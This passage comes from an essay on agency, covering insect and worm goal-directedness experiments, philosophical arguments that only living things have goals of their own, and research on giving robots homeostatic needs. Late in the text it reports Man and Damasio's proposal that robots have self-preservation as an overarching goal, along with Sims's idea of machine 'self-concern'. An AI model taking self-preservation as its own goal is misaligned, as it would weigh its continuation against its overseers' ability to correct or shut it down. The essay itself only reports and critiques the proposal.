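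| Teschner, 1959 | *Ammophila sabulosa* | At most 3 or 4 repetitions |
| Brockmann, 1985 | 31 great golden diggers | 12 repeated the visit all 15 times, 10 broke out, 5 gave up searching, 4 did not finish for other reasons |

The repetition may also be less stupid than it looks. Some wasps use the trip into the burrow to turn round, and Jane Brockmann thought that going in each time helps keep prey from getting stuck when the wasp pulls it in backwards. One wasp on a steep sandy slope lost her caterpillar six times, though no experimenter had moved it. On the seventh try she gripped it in the middle and braked it with her legs while she turned.

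The corrected story removes a bad argument that insects don't act for goals, but it isn't good evidence that they do. A wasp might stop repeating the routine because her response weakens with repetition, and the experimenters never changed how much she valued the cricket.

### Beetle larvae and bumblebees

Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti (2024), in *Goal-directed behavior in Tenebrio molitor larvae*, changed the value of a food that mealworms, the larvae of a beetle, had learned to find. The larvae learned that one branch of a Y-shaped maze led to a slice of apple hidden behind a door. All 27 met the standard of four correct choices out of five on the first day, and 20 met it again the next morning. The researchers then split these 20 into two groups of ten. In a separate dish, one group ate apple and then got a drop of lemon in the mouth, which mealworms dislike. The control group got the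 lemon after eating wheat bran.

When the larvae were returned to the maze, with no food in either branch, none of those in the apple-and-lemon group entered the target branch on the first trial, while all the controls did. Over five trials, the rates averaged 14.5% for the apple-and-lemon group and 58% for the controls. The controls' visits declined gradually, as one would expect when a habit or an expectation goes unrewarded. A pilot experiment had shown that larvae with an aversion to one food still accept another, so the lemon had not put them off eating altogether.

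The contrast is striking, even with only ten animals in a group. Dissegna and colleagues argue that anyone who accepts the rats' refusal to press as goal-directed must accept the larvae's refusal too. But the parallel is incomplete, because rats have also passed the contingency degradation test. A larva might head for the side it associates with good food without registering that its own turn gets it there. This is less likely because the two branches looked alike, but it is still possible because left and right differed. Even reflexes can change with the value of a reward. In an earlier experiment, honeybees extended their tongues to an odour that predicted fructose, and did so less after fructose had led them to swallow bitter quinine.

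An experiment on bumblebees tested whether an insect can reach a goal in a way it has never practised. Akshaye Bhambore, Olli Loukola and colleagues in Finland published it in *Science*, and Greg (2026) describes it in *A bumble bee solved a puzzle*. The researchers hung a blue flower full of sugar water from the ceiling of a small arena, out of reach from the floor. The bees already knew that blue flowers held sugar and that a small ball was harmless, but nobody had taught them to combine the two. They rolled the ball under the flower, climbed on it and drank.

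A bee might do this by keeping the flower in view and nudging the ball until the two were close together. So in the hardest version, the bees could not see the flower from where the ball started and had to remember which side to push it to. They still succeeded, and Loukola calls this true goal-directed behaviour. Hiding the flower rules out steering by sight, so their success is good evidence that something inside the bee kept track of a place worth reaching. As Greg describes it, the experiment did not test whether the bees would leave the ball alone after sugar was made unpleasant. It bears more on planning than on the desire criterion, and Loukola himself does not claim that bees think like humans.

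### A worm with 302 neurons

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a roundworm that feeds on bacteria. Researchers can't train it to press a lever for food, so they study the choices it makes without training. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* applied a test from economics, the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference. If an animal takes meal A when it could have had meal B, it reveals that it likes A at least as much as B. The axiom then forbids it to take B when it could have had A and more food besides, and it forbids such reversals across chains of choices too. If an animal's choices pass the test, one can assign each meal a number, called its utility, so that the animal always appears to pick the available meal with the highest number. The study found that the worms choose as if they were maximising utility.

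The words "as if" matter because the test measures whether choices are consistent, and a simple mechanism can produce very consistent choices. An animal with a fixed chemical preference would pass even if it had no expectation of what eating would be like.

*Accept–reject decision-making revealed via a quantitative and ethological study* (2025) adds that the worm's choices change with its condition and past. Among small, thin patches of bacteria, the worms at first rejected several and kept exploring, then began to accept similar ones. In the researchers' model, this switch depended on what the worm sensed, how well fed it was and how rich the recently visited patches had been. They tested the model's predictions on starved worms and on mutants with defective senses. Walter's tortoises also reacted differently to the same lamp when their batteries ran low, but they kept no record of earlier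 lamps.

How much worms learn is less clear. The Universitat de Girona reports a study by Leonard Nigrini and colleagues in which seemingly complex learning in *C. elegans* needed only alpha conditioning. Alpha conditioning is an older and simpler form of learning in which experience strengthens an existing connection without creating a new one. If these worms generally learn this way, it will be hard to find evidence that they know what their own movements cause.

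### Which kind of agency each animal has shown

The evidence for intentional agency is strongest in rats, because their actions can depend on both what the actions cause and how much the rats value the result. Someone who agrees with Davidson that belief requires language will want another word for what rats have, but the experimental results stay the same. Mice have passed much the same devaluation test. Intentional agency is a serious possibility in mealworms and bumblebees, but part of the evidence is missing for each. The worm's flexible feeding so far shows only functional agency.

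These experiments do not test agency in the self-maintaining sense, and they provide only a little evidence about whose goals the animals pursue. The rat stops wanting pellets because it has been ill, without instruction from anyone, so the goal looks very much like its own. But a machine would behave the same way in the test if its designer had stored a value for pellets and lowered it overnight. The Transmitter's essay applied a single definition of agency to a worm on a chemical gradient and a mouse in a pantry. Both animals pursue food, but experimenters have shown only in rodents that an animal does so because it knows what its action will bring.

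## The argument that only living things have goals of their own, 2009 to 2026

Some biologists and philosophers think that a goal belongs to a system when the system's continued existence depends on pursuing it, and that so far only living things meet this condition. A rat that stops pressing a lever for food pellets after an illness behaves just like a machine whose designer has lowered the number it stores for the value of pellets. On this view the two still differ, because a rat that keeps eating what poisons it will get sick and may die, while the machine will be in the same condition whichever number it stores.

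The view starts from a description of cells. In the early 1970s the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the word autopoiesis, from the Greek for "self" and "making". It means that a living system continuously produces the parts and boundary that make it up. In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Jaeger (2023) explains it through three processes in a single cell. Metabolism produces proteins, fats and the building blocks of DNA. These fold and assemble into enzymes and membranes, but only if the fluid inside the cell has the right composition. The membrane and its transport proteins maintain that composition by controlling what enters and leaves. Each process needs the other two. A candle flame also keeps itself going for a while, but it isn't autopoietic because it doesn't make its wick.

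### Three conditions for being an agent

In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde complained that the usual definitions of an agent leave the important words unexplained. For example, a standard AI textbook defines an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, but this definition doesn't explain what acting is. They began with a loose description of an agent as a system that does something by itself, according to goals or norms, in a particular environment, and drew three conditions for agency from it.

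Individuality means the system sets itself apart from its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a pen form a "workplace" only because a person finds it useful to group them. If every system needed an observer to draw its boundary, each observer would need another, without end. An organism stops this regress because it determines what belongs to it by producing its own parts.

Interactional asymmetry means that the system is the source of what it does. Barandiaran and colleagues considered defining this by who supplies the energy, but a gliding bird uses the wind's energy and is still acting. They also considered statistical measures of influence. These have trouble with two people going over a cliff, one of whom dives while the other falls, because gravity governs both paths almost entirely. The diver differs in having changed the terms on which the world acts on her. In a slightly simplified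 notation:

dS/dt = F(S, E; Q)

dE/dt = G(S, E; Q)

Δp = H(S), during a limited time T, where p is part of Q

S is the state of the system, E is the state of the environment, and Q is the set of conditions that shape how they affect each other. The first two equations are symmetrical, but the third is asymmetrical because the system changes some of the conditions, p, and the environment typically does not. For example, the ground holds a diver up until a few muscle movements change p and put her in free fall. Barandiaran and colleagues concede that a modeller can often choose whether to treat something as a condition or as an ordinary variable, so this is not yet an objective measurement of the asymmetry.

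Normativity means that the activity can succeed or fail by the system's own standard. A planet doesn't meet this condition, because it cannot fail to obey the laws of physics. A person with Parkinson's disease is the source of their tremor, but the tremor isn't an action because it serves no norm of theirs. The conditions must also hold together. When a mother cat warms her kitten, the kitten's own need is met, but the kitten isn't acting, because the mother provides the warmth.

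A bacterium swimming up a sugar gradient satisfies all three conditions. It swims in fairly straight runs and occasionally tumbles into a new direction. It tumbles less often while the sugar concentration is rising, so runs toward more sugar last longer. Barandiaran and colleagues do not discuss robot vacuum cleaners, but their remarks on robots in general make clear how one would fare.

| Condition | Bacterium in a sugar gradient | Robot vacuum cleaner |
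|---|---|---|
| Individuality | Met: it makes and repairs its own parts and membrane | Not met: a factory made the parts, and people decide whether the charging dock belongs to it |
| Interactional asymmetry | Met: it changes how its flagella turn, and so which sugar it reaches | Apparently met: it changes its own course |
| Normativity | Met: its metabolism needs the sugar to continue | Not met: the clean floor matters to the owner |

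The vacuum cleaner's battery complicates this result. The full definition requires a network of processes that each depend on another, enable another, and would run down alone. The cleaner's program needs electricity to run, and the supply of electricity depends on the program steering the cleaner to its dock. On a literal reading of the definition, these two processes form a very small network of the required kind. Walter's tortoises would have had one too if their recharging had worked.

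Barandiaran and colleagues can reply that an agent's identity must be at stake in what it does. A bacterium that runs out of food eventually falls apart and nobody can restart it, whereas a robot vacuum cleaner with a flat battery stays intact until someone recharges it. This reply is convincing, but it makes the condition a matter of degree, since a system can have more or less to lose. Engineers could give a robot more to lose, and some have built machines with internal needs.

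Barandiaran and colleagues also hold that life is enough for agency but not necessary for it. The self-sustaining network in their definition could consist of patterns of brain activity, loops of sensing and moving, or social habits, and they thought robots were a good way to study this possibility. They ruled out systems that only optimise a function somebody else has fixed. That excludes a robot trained by reinforcement learning on a reward its designer wrote, even if it does its task well.

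### Jaeger's case against artificial agents

Johannes Jaeger, who is in the philosophy department of the University of Vienna, builds on this tradition but comes to a much harsher conclusion about AI. His paper, which he revised in 2024, proposes replacing the name "artificial intelligence" with "algorithmic mimicry". The argument runs as follows:

1. Organisms make themselves and therefore set their own goals, the most basic of which is to stay alive. People give algorithms their goals.
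2. An organism's symbolic and physical sides are inseparable, whereas computers keep software apart from hardware.
3. Organisms live in a large world, where most problems are ill-defined. Algorithms work in a small world, where someone has defined every variable and rule.
4. Algorithms therefore only imitate agency. Since setting one's own goals is part of general intelligence, they cannot have that either.

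For Jaeger, even a bacterium that swims towards food has a goal. The goal need not be a thought, and nobody told the bacterium to stay alive. He thinks modern training methods only make it harder to see where an algorithm's goal comes from. Nobody tells a language model what to write in each case, but people have still given it the task of completing text.

The genetic code is the easiest way to understand his second premise. A genome resembles a program in that triplets of DNA letters stand for amino acids, but the enzymes that read the genome are themselves products of reading it. A computer program doesn't build the processor that runs it. The enzymes also work only after folding into the right shape, which depends on the fluid in the cell and isn't specified by any stretch of DNA. Jaeger thinks putting a computer program in a robot changes little, because engineers still have to supply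 the cameras, the motors and the rules that connect them to the software.

The third premise uses the terms "small world" and "large world", which come from the statistician Leonard Savage. Chess is a small world because its rules fix every possible position and move. In a large world, information is scarce and sometimes misleading, and an organism must work out what is relevant before it can solve anything. AI researchers have long struggled with a narrower version of this difficulty, called the frame problem. Jaeger thinks that even a bacterium can work out what is relevant, because it can tell nutrients from toxins, but that nothing is relevant to an algorithm.

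This premise bears most directly on household robots, and it is the weakest of the three. A camera image is a well-defined array of numbers, but the array doesn't show whether the glass in the image has a crack on its far side. Like an animal, a robot in a kitchen has partial and misleading information about a world far larger than its data. The bacterium's contact with its surroundings is narrower still. Barandiaran and colleagues point out that, from the bacterium's own point of view, its environment is a series of rising and falling concentrations, without any notion of space. Evolution, not the bacterium, determined which chemicals matter, and an engineer who chooses a robot's sensors does a comparable job.

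Software can also make some judgements of relevance. Chai and Railton describe an agent that is asked for a cinema ticket and, without further prompting, checks showtimes, reviews and the user's known tastes before buying one. They add that larger models and more data may not be enough to meet the challenge of a genuinely open world. Jaeger could answer that the showtimes matter only because the user wants to see a film. That is true, but it makes the third premise depend on the first, because the remaining objection is that nothing in the algorithm's world matters to the algorithm, however large that world is.

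The last step follows partly from Jaeger's definition of general intelligence, which lists seven features, including defining and adjusting one's own goals. Someone who measures general intelligence by the range of tasks a system can perform will not accept this list. Jaeger grants that algorithms outdo people at many well-defined tasks, and he recommends treating them as tools that extend human intelligence. He firmly accepts that animals have something AI products lack, but he does not urge engineers to build it into them.

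### History, chance and imposed values

Three papers from 2025 reach similar conclusions about current AI but disagree about what it lacks. Soto and Sonnenschein (2025), in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, emphasise the history and material of living things. Every organism comes from an earlier organism, whereas a flame can start spontaneously. They also see a cell's functions as inseparable from its particular proteins, membranes and DNA, unlike a hammer, which can be made from any material that drives nails. They cite the French biologist Xavier Bichat's observation that living things fall ill and rocks don't, and argue that only something with norms of its own can depart from them. If a machine seems to act, they attribute the agency to the people who made it.

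If the appeal to history strictly requires descent from other cells, then the first cells were not agents, even though they fed and maintained themselves like their descendants. The argument from material doesn't show that agency requires biological molecules just because all known agents are made of them. All known flying animals are made of them too, yet aeroplanes fly. Soto and Sonnenschein need to explain why agency is more like digestion, which requires particular chemistry, than like flight.

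Noble and Noble (2025), in *Could Artificial Intelligence (AI) Become a Responsible Agent*, think AI systems lack agency because they don't use chance the way organisms do. Organisms harness random events at every level, from the channels that let ions through a cell's membrane to the immune system, which mutates its own genes at a high rate to find useful antibodies. Decisions, they say, resemble poker more than chess. They argue that adding a random number generator to a program is not enough, because an organism constrains chance on many levels at once. Ashby's homeostat already did something similar on one level, drawing random settings until it was stable. Noble and Noble can fairly answer that organisms do this on many levels, but that looks like a difference engineers could reduce.

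Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, distinguish basic agency from full autonomy. They judge basic agency by three criteria that Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders proposed in 2004: interacting with the environment, acting without constant direction, and adapting through experience. They say that a bacterium meets these criteria but machine learning systems do not, because those systems stay within objectives that people programmed beforehand. But the bacterium also stays within an objective, survival, that it did not choose and cannot revise, so if preset objectives rule out basic agency, the bacterium lacks it too.

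Their argument about full autonomy is better. An autonomous person can examine her values and change them. Formosa and colleagues compare AI systems to people who grew up under strongly oppressive socialisation, because training imposes values that the systems cannot critically revise. But the comparison supports only a limited conclusion, since people with such an upbringing clearly have goals and act on them, even though they are less than fully autonomous. A mouse can't examine its values either, so the test doesn't separate animals from AI systems.

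### Does a goal's origin make it less one's own?

The pantry mouse feels hunger because animals that failed to look for food left few descendants, not because it chose to. If a vacuum cleaner's goal is not its own because it came from outside, then the mouse's goal does not seem to be its own either.

Sheepdogs are a problem for the possible reply that evolution has no purposes, whereas a designer gives a machine a goal for the designer's benefit. Farmers bred sheepdogs for generations to herd sheep for the farmers' benefit, but the urge to herd is surely the dog's own. A border collie that rounds up children in a park doesn't seem to be pursuing a farmer's goal.

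Defenders can better answer this by looking at how the system works now instead of how it came about. The mouse consists of processes that will stop if it doesn't eat, so food matters to it, whatever produced the hunger. Barandiaran and colleagues say much the same about social norms, which come partly from other people, although a person can take them on, succeed or fail by them, and suffer the effects of failing. This answers the objection about evolution, but defenders who give it must accept that a machine could come to own its designer's goal if the machine's organisation depended on reaching it. Neither Jaeger's point that an algorithm's goals "ultimately" come from a person nor the history that Soto and Sonnenschein require would then decide whether the goal was the machine's own.

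*Can AI systems have free will?* argues from human responsibility. Nobody would have free will if it required control over everything that had shaped their character and desires. Courts require much less. A judge treats a planned crime differently from harm done by a sleepwalker, because only the planner had the ordinary capacities for choice and control. The paper would apply the same standard to AI. There is then no reason to deny that a system acts on its goals just because it got them from training, as a person's upbringing is no general excuse for what they do.

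Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, wants an account of agency that is neutral about whether an agent came from evolution, design or some other process. But he rates a system's autonomy lower the more it relies on what it had from the start rather than on what it has learned. He rates cats highly because they behave flexibly and acquire new preferences during their lives. The same rule applies to animals and machines, so a robot that learned most of what it does could be more autonomous than an insect with a fixed routine.

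### Goals that work against survival

If staying alive is an organism's primary goal, behaviour that endangers its life needs an explanation. A worker honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies. Smokers damage their lungs, and climbers risk their lives to reach a summit.

Jaeger deals with self-sacrifice in a footnote. Organisms that sacrifice themselves mostly do so for the benefit of offspring, relatives or other members of their species, and natural selection can favour this. He says human suicide is an exception, but that it takes considerable effort to overcome the instinct to survive. His explanation of sacrifice is good biology, but it weakens his first premise. The bee's sting helps the colony, and her self-production does not require it. If selection among colonies supplied that goal, then an organism's goals do not all come from making itself.

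Barandiaran and colleagues have a better defence, because their definition requires only that an action help to maintain some of the processes that make up the agent. A habit can be such a process. Smoking harms the body, but each cigarette strengthens the habit that leads to the next one. A climber may likewise be maintaining a way of life. Suicide still doesn't fit the definition, because it ends all of these processes. Barandiaran and colleagues allow that an agent may respond to a tension that doesn't threaten its existence, but they assume that doing so helps to avert greater dangers.

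This defence is awkward to combine with the experiments on rats. By Heyes and Dickinson's criteria, a rat that presses a lever out of habit for food it dislikes is not acting for a goal. If habits are self-sustaining norms, the same rat might count as serving a norm of its own. An animal's own goal, in the self-maintaining sense, can therefore be something it does not want in the ordinary sense. The defence also implies that machines could have goals of their own, as Barandiaran and colleagues intended, because a self-strengthening pattern of behaviour does not obviously require a metabolism.

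### A lack in principle or a lack of engineering?

Jaeger's wording varies. He writes that a language model will never set its own goals, that true agency in artificial systems is extremely unlikely, and that general intelligence, if anyone creates it, will come from a biological laboratory. These statements are consistent if he means that software on conventional digital computers cannot have agency but other artificial systems perhaps could.

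Jaeger admits that programs can simulate self-production. John von Neumann described patterns that build copies of themselves on a grid of cells, and some later programs can rewrite their own rules. Jaeger holds that a simulation must leave something out, relying on a mathematical argument by the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen. His simpler argument, which does not depend on Rosen, is that an organism must work constantly to stay in existence and an algorithm does not. Someone can save a simulated cell, delete it and load it again next year, and nothing that happens to the cell inside the simulation endangers the saved file.

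That is a good argument about software, but a robot also has a body that wears out. Jaeger says a robot would count as self-producing only if its software generated its own hardware according to its own goals. This would take an architecture that nobody has designed, computing that does not divide hardware from software, and materials far more adaptable than today's. He calls chips modelled on nerve cells a tiny first step. These requirements are mostly engineering problems, though he doubts anyone will solve them.

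None of the others claims to have proved that artificial agency is impossible. Soto and Sonnenschein call it unlikely, and Formosa and colleagues leave the question open for future systems. Barandiaran and colleagues mention self-propelled oil droplets among the models that begin to connect a system's movement with its own chemistry. Noble and Noble think that a machine that used chance in the right way could become a responsible agent, and they want regulation of research that might produce one by accident. They write that the distinction between the living and the artificial would collapse if this happened. A defender could still say that only living things have goals of their own by counting the new machine as alive, but that claim would no longer rule out building a machine with its own goals.

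### Accounts that measure what a system can do

Functional accounts start from what a system can do and leave open how it stays in existence. Chai and Railton use a sponge larva to illustrate the difference between acting and merely moving. The larva swims towards light, dodges threats and finds a place on a reef to anchor. A grain of sand in the current might trace the same path, but only the larva uses information and its own resources to get there. Chai and Railton's seven capacities matter mainly because they work together. A system that represents its options and has a goal can form expectations, and wrong expectations give it something to learn from.

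They also explain why agency and survival go together in nature. The earliest agents had to find food and reproduce, and those with these capacities flourished because the capacities help to solve such problems. On this account, agency evolved because it helped organisms survive, but it does not consist in surviving, and a machine could have the same capacities for another reason.

Dung divides agency into five dimensions, each with lower and higher degrees:

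| Dimension | A low degree | A high degree |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | A bacterium avoids a harmful chemical; a chess program tries to win a queen | The system chooses by weighing the value of outcomes and what its actions cause |
| Autonomy | A game-playing program acts without waiting for a prompt | A cat learns flexibly and acquires new preferences |
| Efficacy | The system acts in a virtual world, or with a person supervising | The system changes the physical world without help |
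| Planning | A trained system takes a step now because it makes a later reward possible | The system carries out coherent plans over long periods |
| Intentionality | Some intelligent animals may have beliefs and act on them | A person reflects on her reasons and endorses or rejects them |

Dung counts one system as more of an agent overall than another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on some. There may therefore be no answer to whether a mouse or a coding agent is more of an agent, because the mouse starts its own activity and moves real objects, while the coding agent may plan further ahead. A chatbot that only answers prompts with text has no efficacy on Dung's scale and hardly any autonomy. When companies turn it into an agent by running it in a loop with tools, they can raise both, but its relation to its own survival stays the same.

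*Can AI systems have free will?* sets three conditions: the system acts on something like beliefs and desires, it has alternatives to choose from, and its beliefs and desires control what it does. A mental state controls an action, in this sense, if the action would not have happened without that state and would still have happened with it in similar circumstances. Suppose a driverless car turns left because its destination is the station. With a different destination it would have gone straight on, and in slightly different traffic it would still have turned left. The destination then explains the turn better than a list of voltages in the car's chips would. The paper doesn't claim that any existing system meets all three conditions, and its approach would allow for degrees.

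The paper quotes Dennett's remark that each human cell is "a mindless mechanism" and that people consist of nothing else. Jaeger holds that a single cell is a true agent and that a self-driving car is not an agent at all. The disagreement is partly about what the word "agency" should be used for. Dung assumes that artificial agents are conceptually possible, because a concept that excluded them could not be used to describe how AI systems differ. That is a reason to find his concept useful, but it can't refute Jaeger's account of organisms. Barandiaran and colleagues want to explain where norms come from, so they consider behaviour weaker evidence of agency than knowledge of how the system is organised.

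The disagreement becomes factual when Jaeger predicts that algorithms will fail at ill-defined problems because they do not maintain themselves. Chai and Railton describe a task that could test this prediction, although they do not present it as a test. A household robot would learn what a family eats, check the fridge and cupboards, notice what was missing, order it and put it away without breaking anything. They consider this extraordinarily hard for present robots. If a robot managed it for a year in an ordinary home, it would do well on most of Dung's dimensions. It would still fail the individuality condition, because engineers had made its parts, and the food would matter only to the family.

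## Attempts to give machines needs of their own, 2000 to 2026

A robot that fails to restock a family's fridge does not go hungry, so some researchers have tried to give machines needs, meaning internal quantities that a machine must act to keep within a certain range. Ashby's earlier homeostat rearranged itself when its magnets swung too far, but it had no other task. The later machines also had to find light, food or warmth. Most exist only in simulation, and some of the most ambitious are still proposals.

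### A controller that rewires itself

In an experiment James Taylor published in 1962, a man wore vision-distorting spectacles until his behaviour adapted to them. Ezequiel Di Paolo put simulated robots through something similar in a model he presented in 2000 and discussed further in 2003. *Homeostatic adaptation to inversion of the visual field and other sensorimotor disruptions* explains that the robots had to approach one light after another. Di Paolo obtained their controllers by artificial evolution, in which a program tries out many controllers, keeps variants of the best and repeats the process. A controller scored well if the robot reached the lights and its artificial nerve cells kept their activity within set bounds. Whenever a cell's activity left those bounds, its connections began to change.

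Di Paolo then swapped the robots' left and right sensors. At first they could no longer approach the lights, and in most cases this drove cells out of bounds, which started the rewiring. After long periods of failure, the robots adapted and approached the lights again. They also eventually recovered from drastic changes to the strength of their sensors and motors. Santos, Husbands and Froese write in *Accommodating Homeostatically Stable Dynamical Regimes to Cope with Different Environmental Conditions* that the robots had evolved only under normal vision, so nothing had prepared them for the swap.

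Nothing in the controller checked whether the robot was getting closer to a light. The rewiring stopped once the cells were back within bounds, so a robot could in principle have regained its internal balance and then ignored the lights. The robots' recovery suggests that evolution had tied the cells' stability to success at the task. Di Paolo called the results promising but preliminary.

Santos and colleagues built a version with only three cells in 2010. One of its rules for changing a connection was:

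Δwⱼᵢ = δ ηⱼᵢ pᵢ zⱼ zᵢ

wⱼᵢ is the strength of the connection from cell j to cell i, and zⱼ and zᵢ are the cells' outputs. η sets the speed and direction of change, and δ keeps the connection strength within limits. pᵢ is zero while the activity of cell i, adjusted for a constant, stays between −2 and 2, so a stable cell's connections do not change.

Santos and colleagues swapped the robot's sensors every 250 simulated seconds. The robot did well under normal vision throughout. Under inverted vision, its performance started near zero and rose over roughly the first 10,000 seconds, until it could cope with both. But the scoring rule had rewarded robots for failing under inverted vision in the first half of their lives and succeeding in the second. The researchers had therefore selected for the improvement they observed, so their result is weaker evidence than Di Paolo's that a robot can adapt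 to something new.

Such mechanisms could help robots keep working with faulty parts. Gonos (2012), in *Bio-inspired adaptive sensing*, found that homeostatic mechanisms in artificial sensory cells could make up for the partial failure of a robot's sensors. This need is very different from hunger, because a cell whose activity leaves its bounds changes its connections, but the robot doesn't run down or fall apart. Di Paolo (2010), in *Robotics Inspired in the Organism*, asks what would make a robot's dealings with the world meaningful to the robot, and he discusses the possibility that habits could form an identity of their own beyond that of the organism.

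### Reward as relief from a need

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer decides how much reward each outcome brings. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, instead calculated the reward from the state of the body. Each quantity that the body regulates, such as glucose or temperature, has a setpoint, which is its ideal value. The distance of all these quantities from their setpoints gives the drive, D:

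D = (Σᵢ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The current level of need i is hᵢ and its setpoint is hᵢ*. The constants n and m determine how steeply the drive grows as needs go unmet. The reward for an outcome is the amount by which it lowers the drive:

r = D(before) − D(after)

Suppose that food is the only need, n is 4 and m is 2. The drive is then the square of the deficit. The table compares the reward for a meal worth 2 units with a fixed reward of 10 for eating.

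| Deficit before the meal | Drive before | Drive after | Reward from the fall in drive | Fixed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 9 | 16 | 10 |
| 3 | 9 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| 0 | 0 | 4 | −4 | 10 |

With the fixed reward, an agent has the same reason to eat its hundredth meal as its first. When the reward comes from the fall in drive, an agent with a deficit of 1 gains nothing by eating, because the meal moves it from 1 below the setpoint to 1 above.

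Under this formula, one need can also reduce the reward for meeting another. Thirst makes food less rewarding, as it seems to do in animals. If the agent has a deficit of 5 in both food and water, its drive is the square root of 5⁴ + 5⁴, or about 35.4. The same meal lowers the drive to about 26.6, so the reward is 8.8 instead of 16. A designer who used fixed rewards would have to write a separate rule for every combination of needs.

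Keramati and Gutkin proved that seeking this reward amounts to keeping the body stable, provided that the agent discounts the future, meaning that it counts later rewards for less. If time passes in steps and γ is the factor by which a reward shrinks with each step of delay, the proof is short:

Σ γᵗ(Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁) = D₀ − (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ Dₜ₊₁

The left side is the total discounted reward. The agent can't change its starting drive, D₀, so it can raise the total only by lowering its later drives. If γ is 1, the last term disappears and, over a finite period, the total depends only on the agent's starting and final drives.

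For example, one agent with a deficit of 3 immediately eats enough to reduce it to 1, then stays there. It receives rewards of 8 and then 0. Another agent starts with the same deficit but lets it grow to 5 before eating enough to reduce it to 1, and receives −16 and then 24. Without discounting, both totals are 8, although the second agent came closer to starving. With a discount factor (γ) of 0.9, the first total is still 8, but the second is only 5.6. Keramati and Gutkin take this as a reason why animals discount rewards.

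An agent with such a reward can also learn to prepare for a need before it arises, which Kirsh thought required concepts. Keramati and Gutkin describe an experiment in which animals received a warning cue each day, followed by an injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. The drop in temperature faded over eight days. When the cue came without ethanol on the ninth day, the animals' temperature rose above normal. In the simulation, an agent could respond to the cue by warming itself or do nothing. It learned to warm itself because this kept its temperature closer to the setpoint over the following day.

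This supported the model as an explanation of animal behavior, but it didn't test whether needs make a robot better at its work. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* also uses the method to model eating. An agent with needs also isn't necessarily goal-directed in the sense that Heyes and Dickinson tested. In the version that Keramati and Gutkin illustrate, the agent stores a value for each response and corrects it after seeing what the response brings. It can learn that pressing a lever is worth more when it is hungry than when it is full, but it would fail a devaluation test in which the food made it ill away from the lever.

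### Who chose the setpoint?

The designer no longer decides how rewarding a meal is but still decides how full the agent should be. If the designer halves the energy setpoint, the agent will seek less energy, and in a simple simulation nothing bad will happen to it. An animal doesn't choose its setpoints either, but its body limits which ones can work. A mouse whose brain regulated its body temperature to 20°C would soon die, regardless of how it got that setpoint.

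In *Self-Concern Across Scales*, Sims (2022) accepts a version of this objection. He considers homeostatic reinforcement learning alongside active inference, in which an agent expects to be in certain states and acts to bring them about. He argues that either method brings machines closer to norms of their own only if the agent can get beyond the values its designer gave it. He suggests letting the agent learn what it needs in surroundings that can really damage it. The setpoints would then depend on something other than the designer's opinion, though the designer would still have built the learning procedure.

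### Robots that can starve or tear

A physical robot needs energy whether or not its program has a variable for it. Most robots get electricity from their owners. Robots such as EcoBot instead use microbial fuel cells, in which bacteria generate current by breaking down organic matter and passing electrons to an electrode. The robot therefore depends on keeping its bacteria fed.

Sims imagines a robot, powered by bacteria in a fuel cell, that seeks out places rich in what the bacteria can digest. The robot would keep the bacteria alive, and they would keep it running. He thinks the bacteria's tendency to keep themselves going might then give rise to a similar tendency in the whole system. Cows lend this idea some support, since a cow relies on microbes to digest grass and the hunger is still the cow's. But a cow also builds and repairs its body from what it eats, while the fuel cell supplies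 only current and can't repair a worn motor. Depending on bacteria also doesn't make the robot forage. If its program ignores food, the robot will stop once the bacteria have nothing left to digest.

Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio wanted robots to be vulnerable to damage as well as to a lack of energy. In their 2019 article, *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, they observed that attempts to build intelligent machines often define intelligence as achieving goals without asking "whose goals?" They argued that a machine in an unpredictable world should have self-preservation as an overarching goal. According to Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, they proposed building robots that sense threats to their existence and expected that such robots would have to develop something equivalent to feelings to guide them.

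Their article proposed this but did not report a robot that had done it. The step from sensing danger to having feelings also needs more support, because one of Walter's robot tortoises could back away from obstacles using only two vacuum tubes. A defender could say that feelings become useful when a body must weigh many threats at once, and the drive in Keramati and Gutkin's model does combine several needs into one quantity. But nobody has shown that a system that computes this quantity feels anything.

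Soft materials have a clearer practical use. Sims points out that when something presses on a living membrane, the membrane's change in shape carries information about both the object and the membrane. A robot with elastic skin could also time how long the skin takes to spring back, since slow recovery may indicate damage. Engineers have put strain sensors into self-healing soft material so that a controller can detect damage to it. A rigid steel arm mostly deteriorates too slowly for the robot to learn from what caused the damage. A skin that can detect a cut may also detect a slipping plate, which would help the robot clear the table. But it would help by improving the robot's sense of touch, and the robot need not care whether the skin survives.

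### Sims on self-concern

Sims calls the tendency of a system to bring about states that keep it going "self-concern". He doesn't mean awareness or a wish to live, and he attributes it to bacteria. He thinks it requires at least three things:

1. The system obtains energy and materials from its surroundings and controls how it uses them to maintain and produce itself.
2. The parts that touch the outside world carry information about both the world and the system's own condition.
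3. The parts and the whole share a fate to some degree, so that each helps to keep the other going.

The third condition, shared fate, is the least familiar. If every cell in a person's body began competing with the others for resources, each cell might still maintain itself, but the person would not. Sims suggests that engineers might imitate this shared fate with robots that depend on one another's contributions, or with robots that house bacteria. He presents no experiment, and says that his conditions are necessary but not sufficient. He notes that even robots that assemble copies of themselves use parts that somebody supplies, whereas a cell makes its own.

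Sims's argument for self-concern begins with a machine that recognises threatening dogs in 99% of cases but does nothing to avoid being bitten. He says such a machine lacks something basic to intelligence. Perhaps it does, but its owner could correct the fault by giving it the goal of avoiding dogs that bite. Self-concern would be a better solution if the dangers were too varied to list. Even then, the designer could give the machine a general goal of avoiding damage, and Sims doesn't show that a robot with such a goal would cope worse than one that really needed to survive.

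### From staying alive to caring for others

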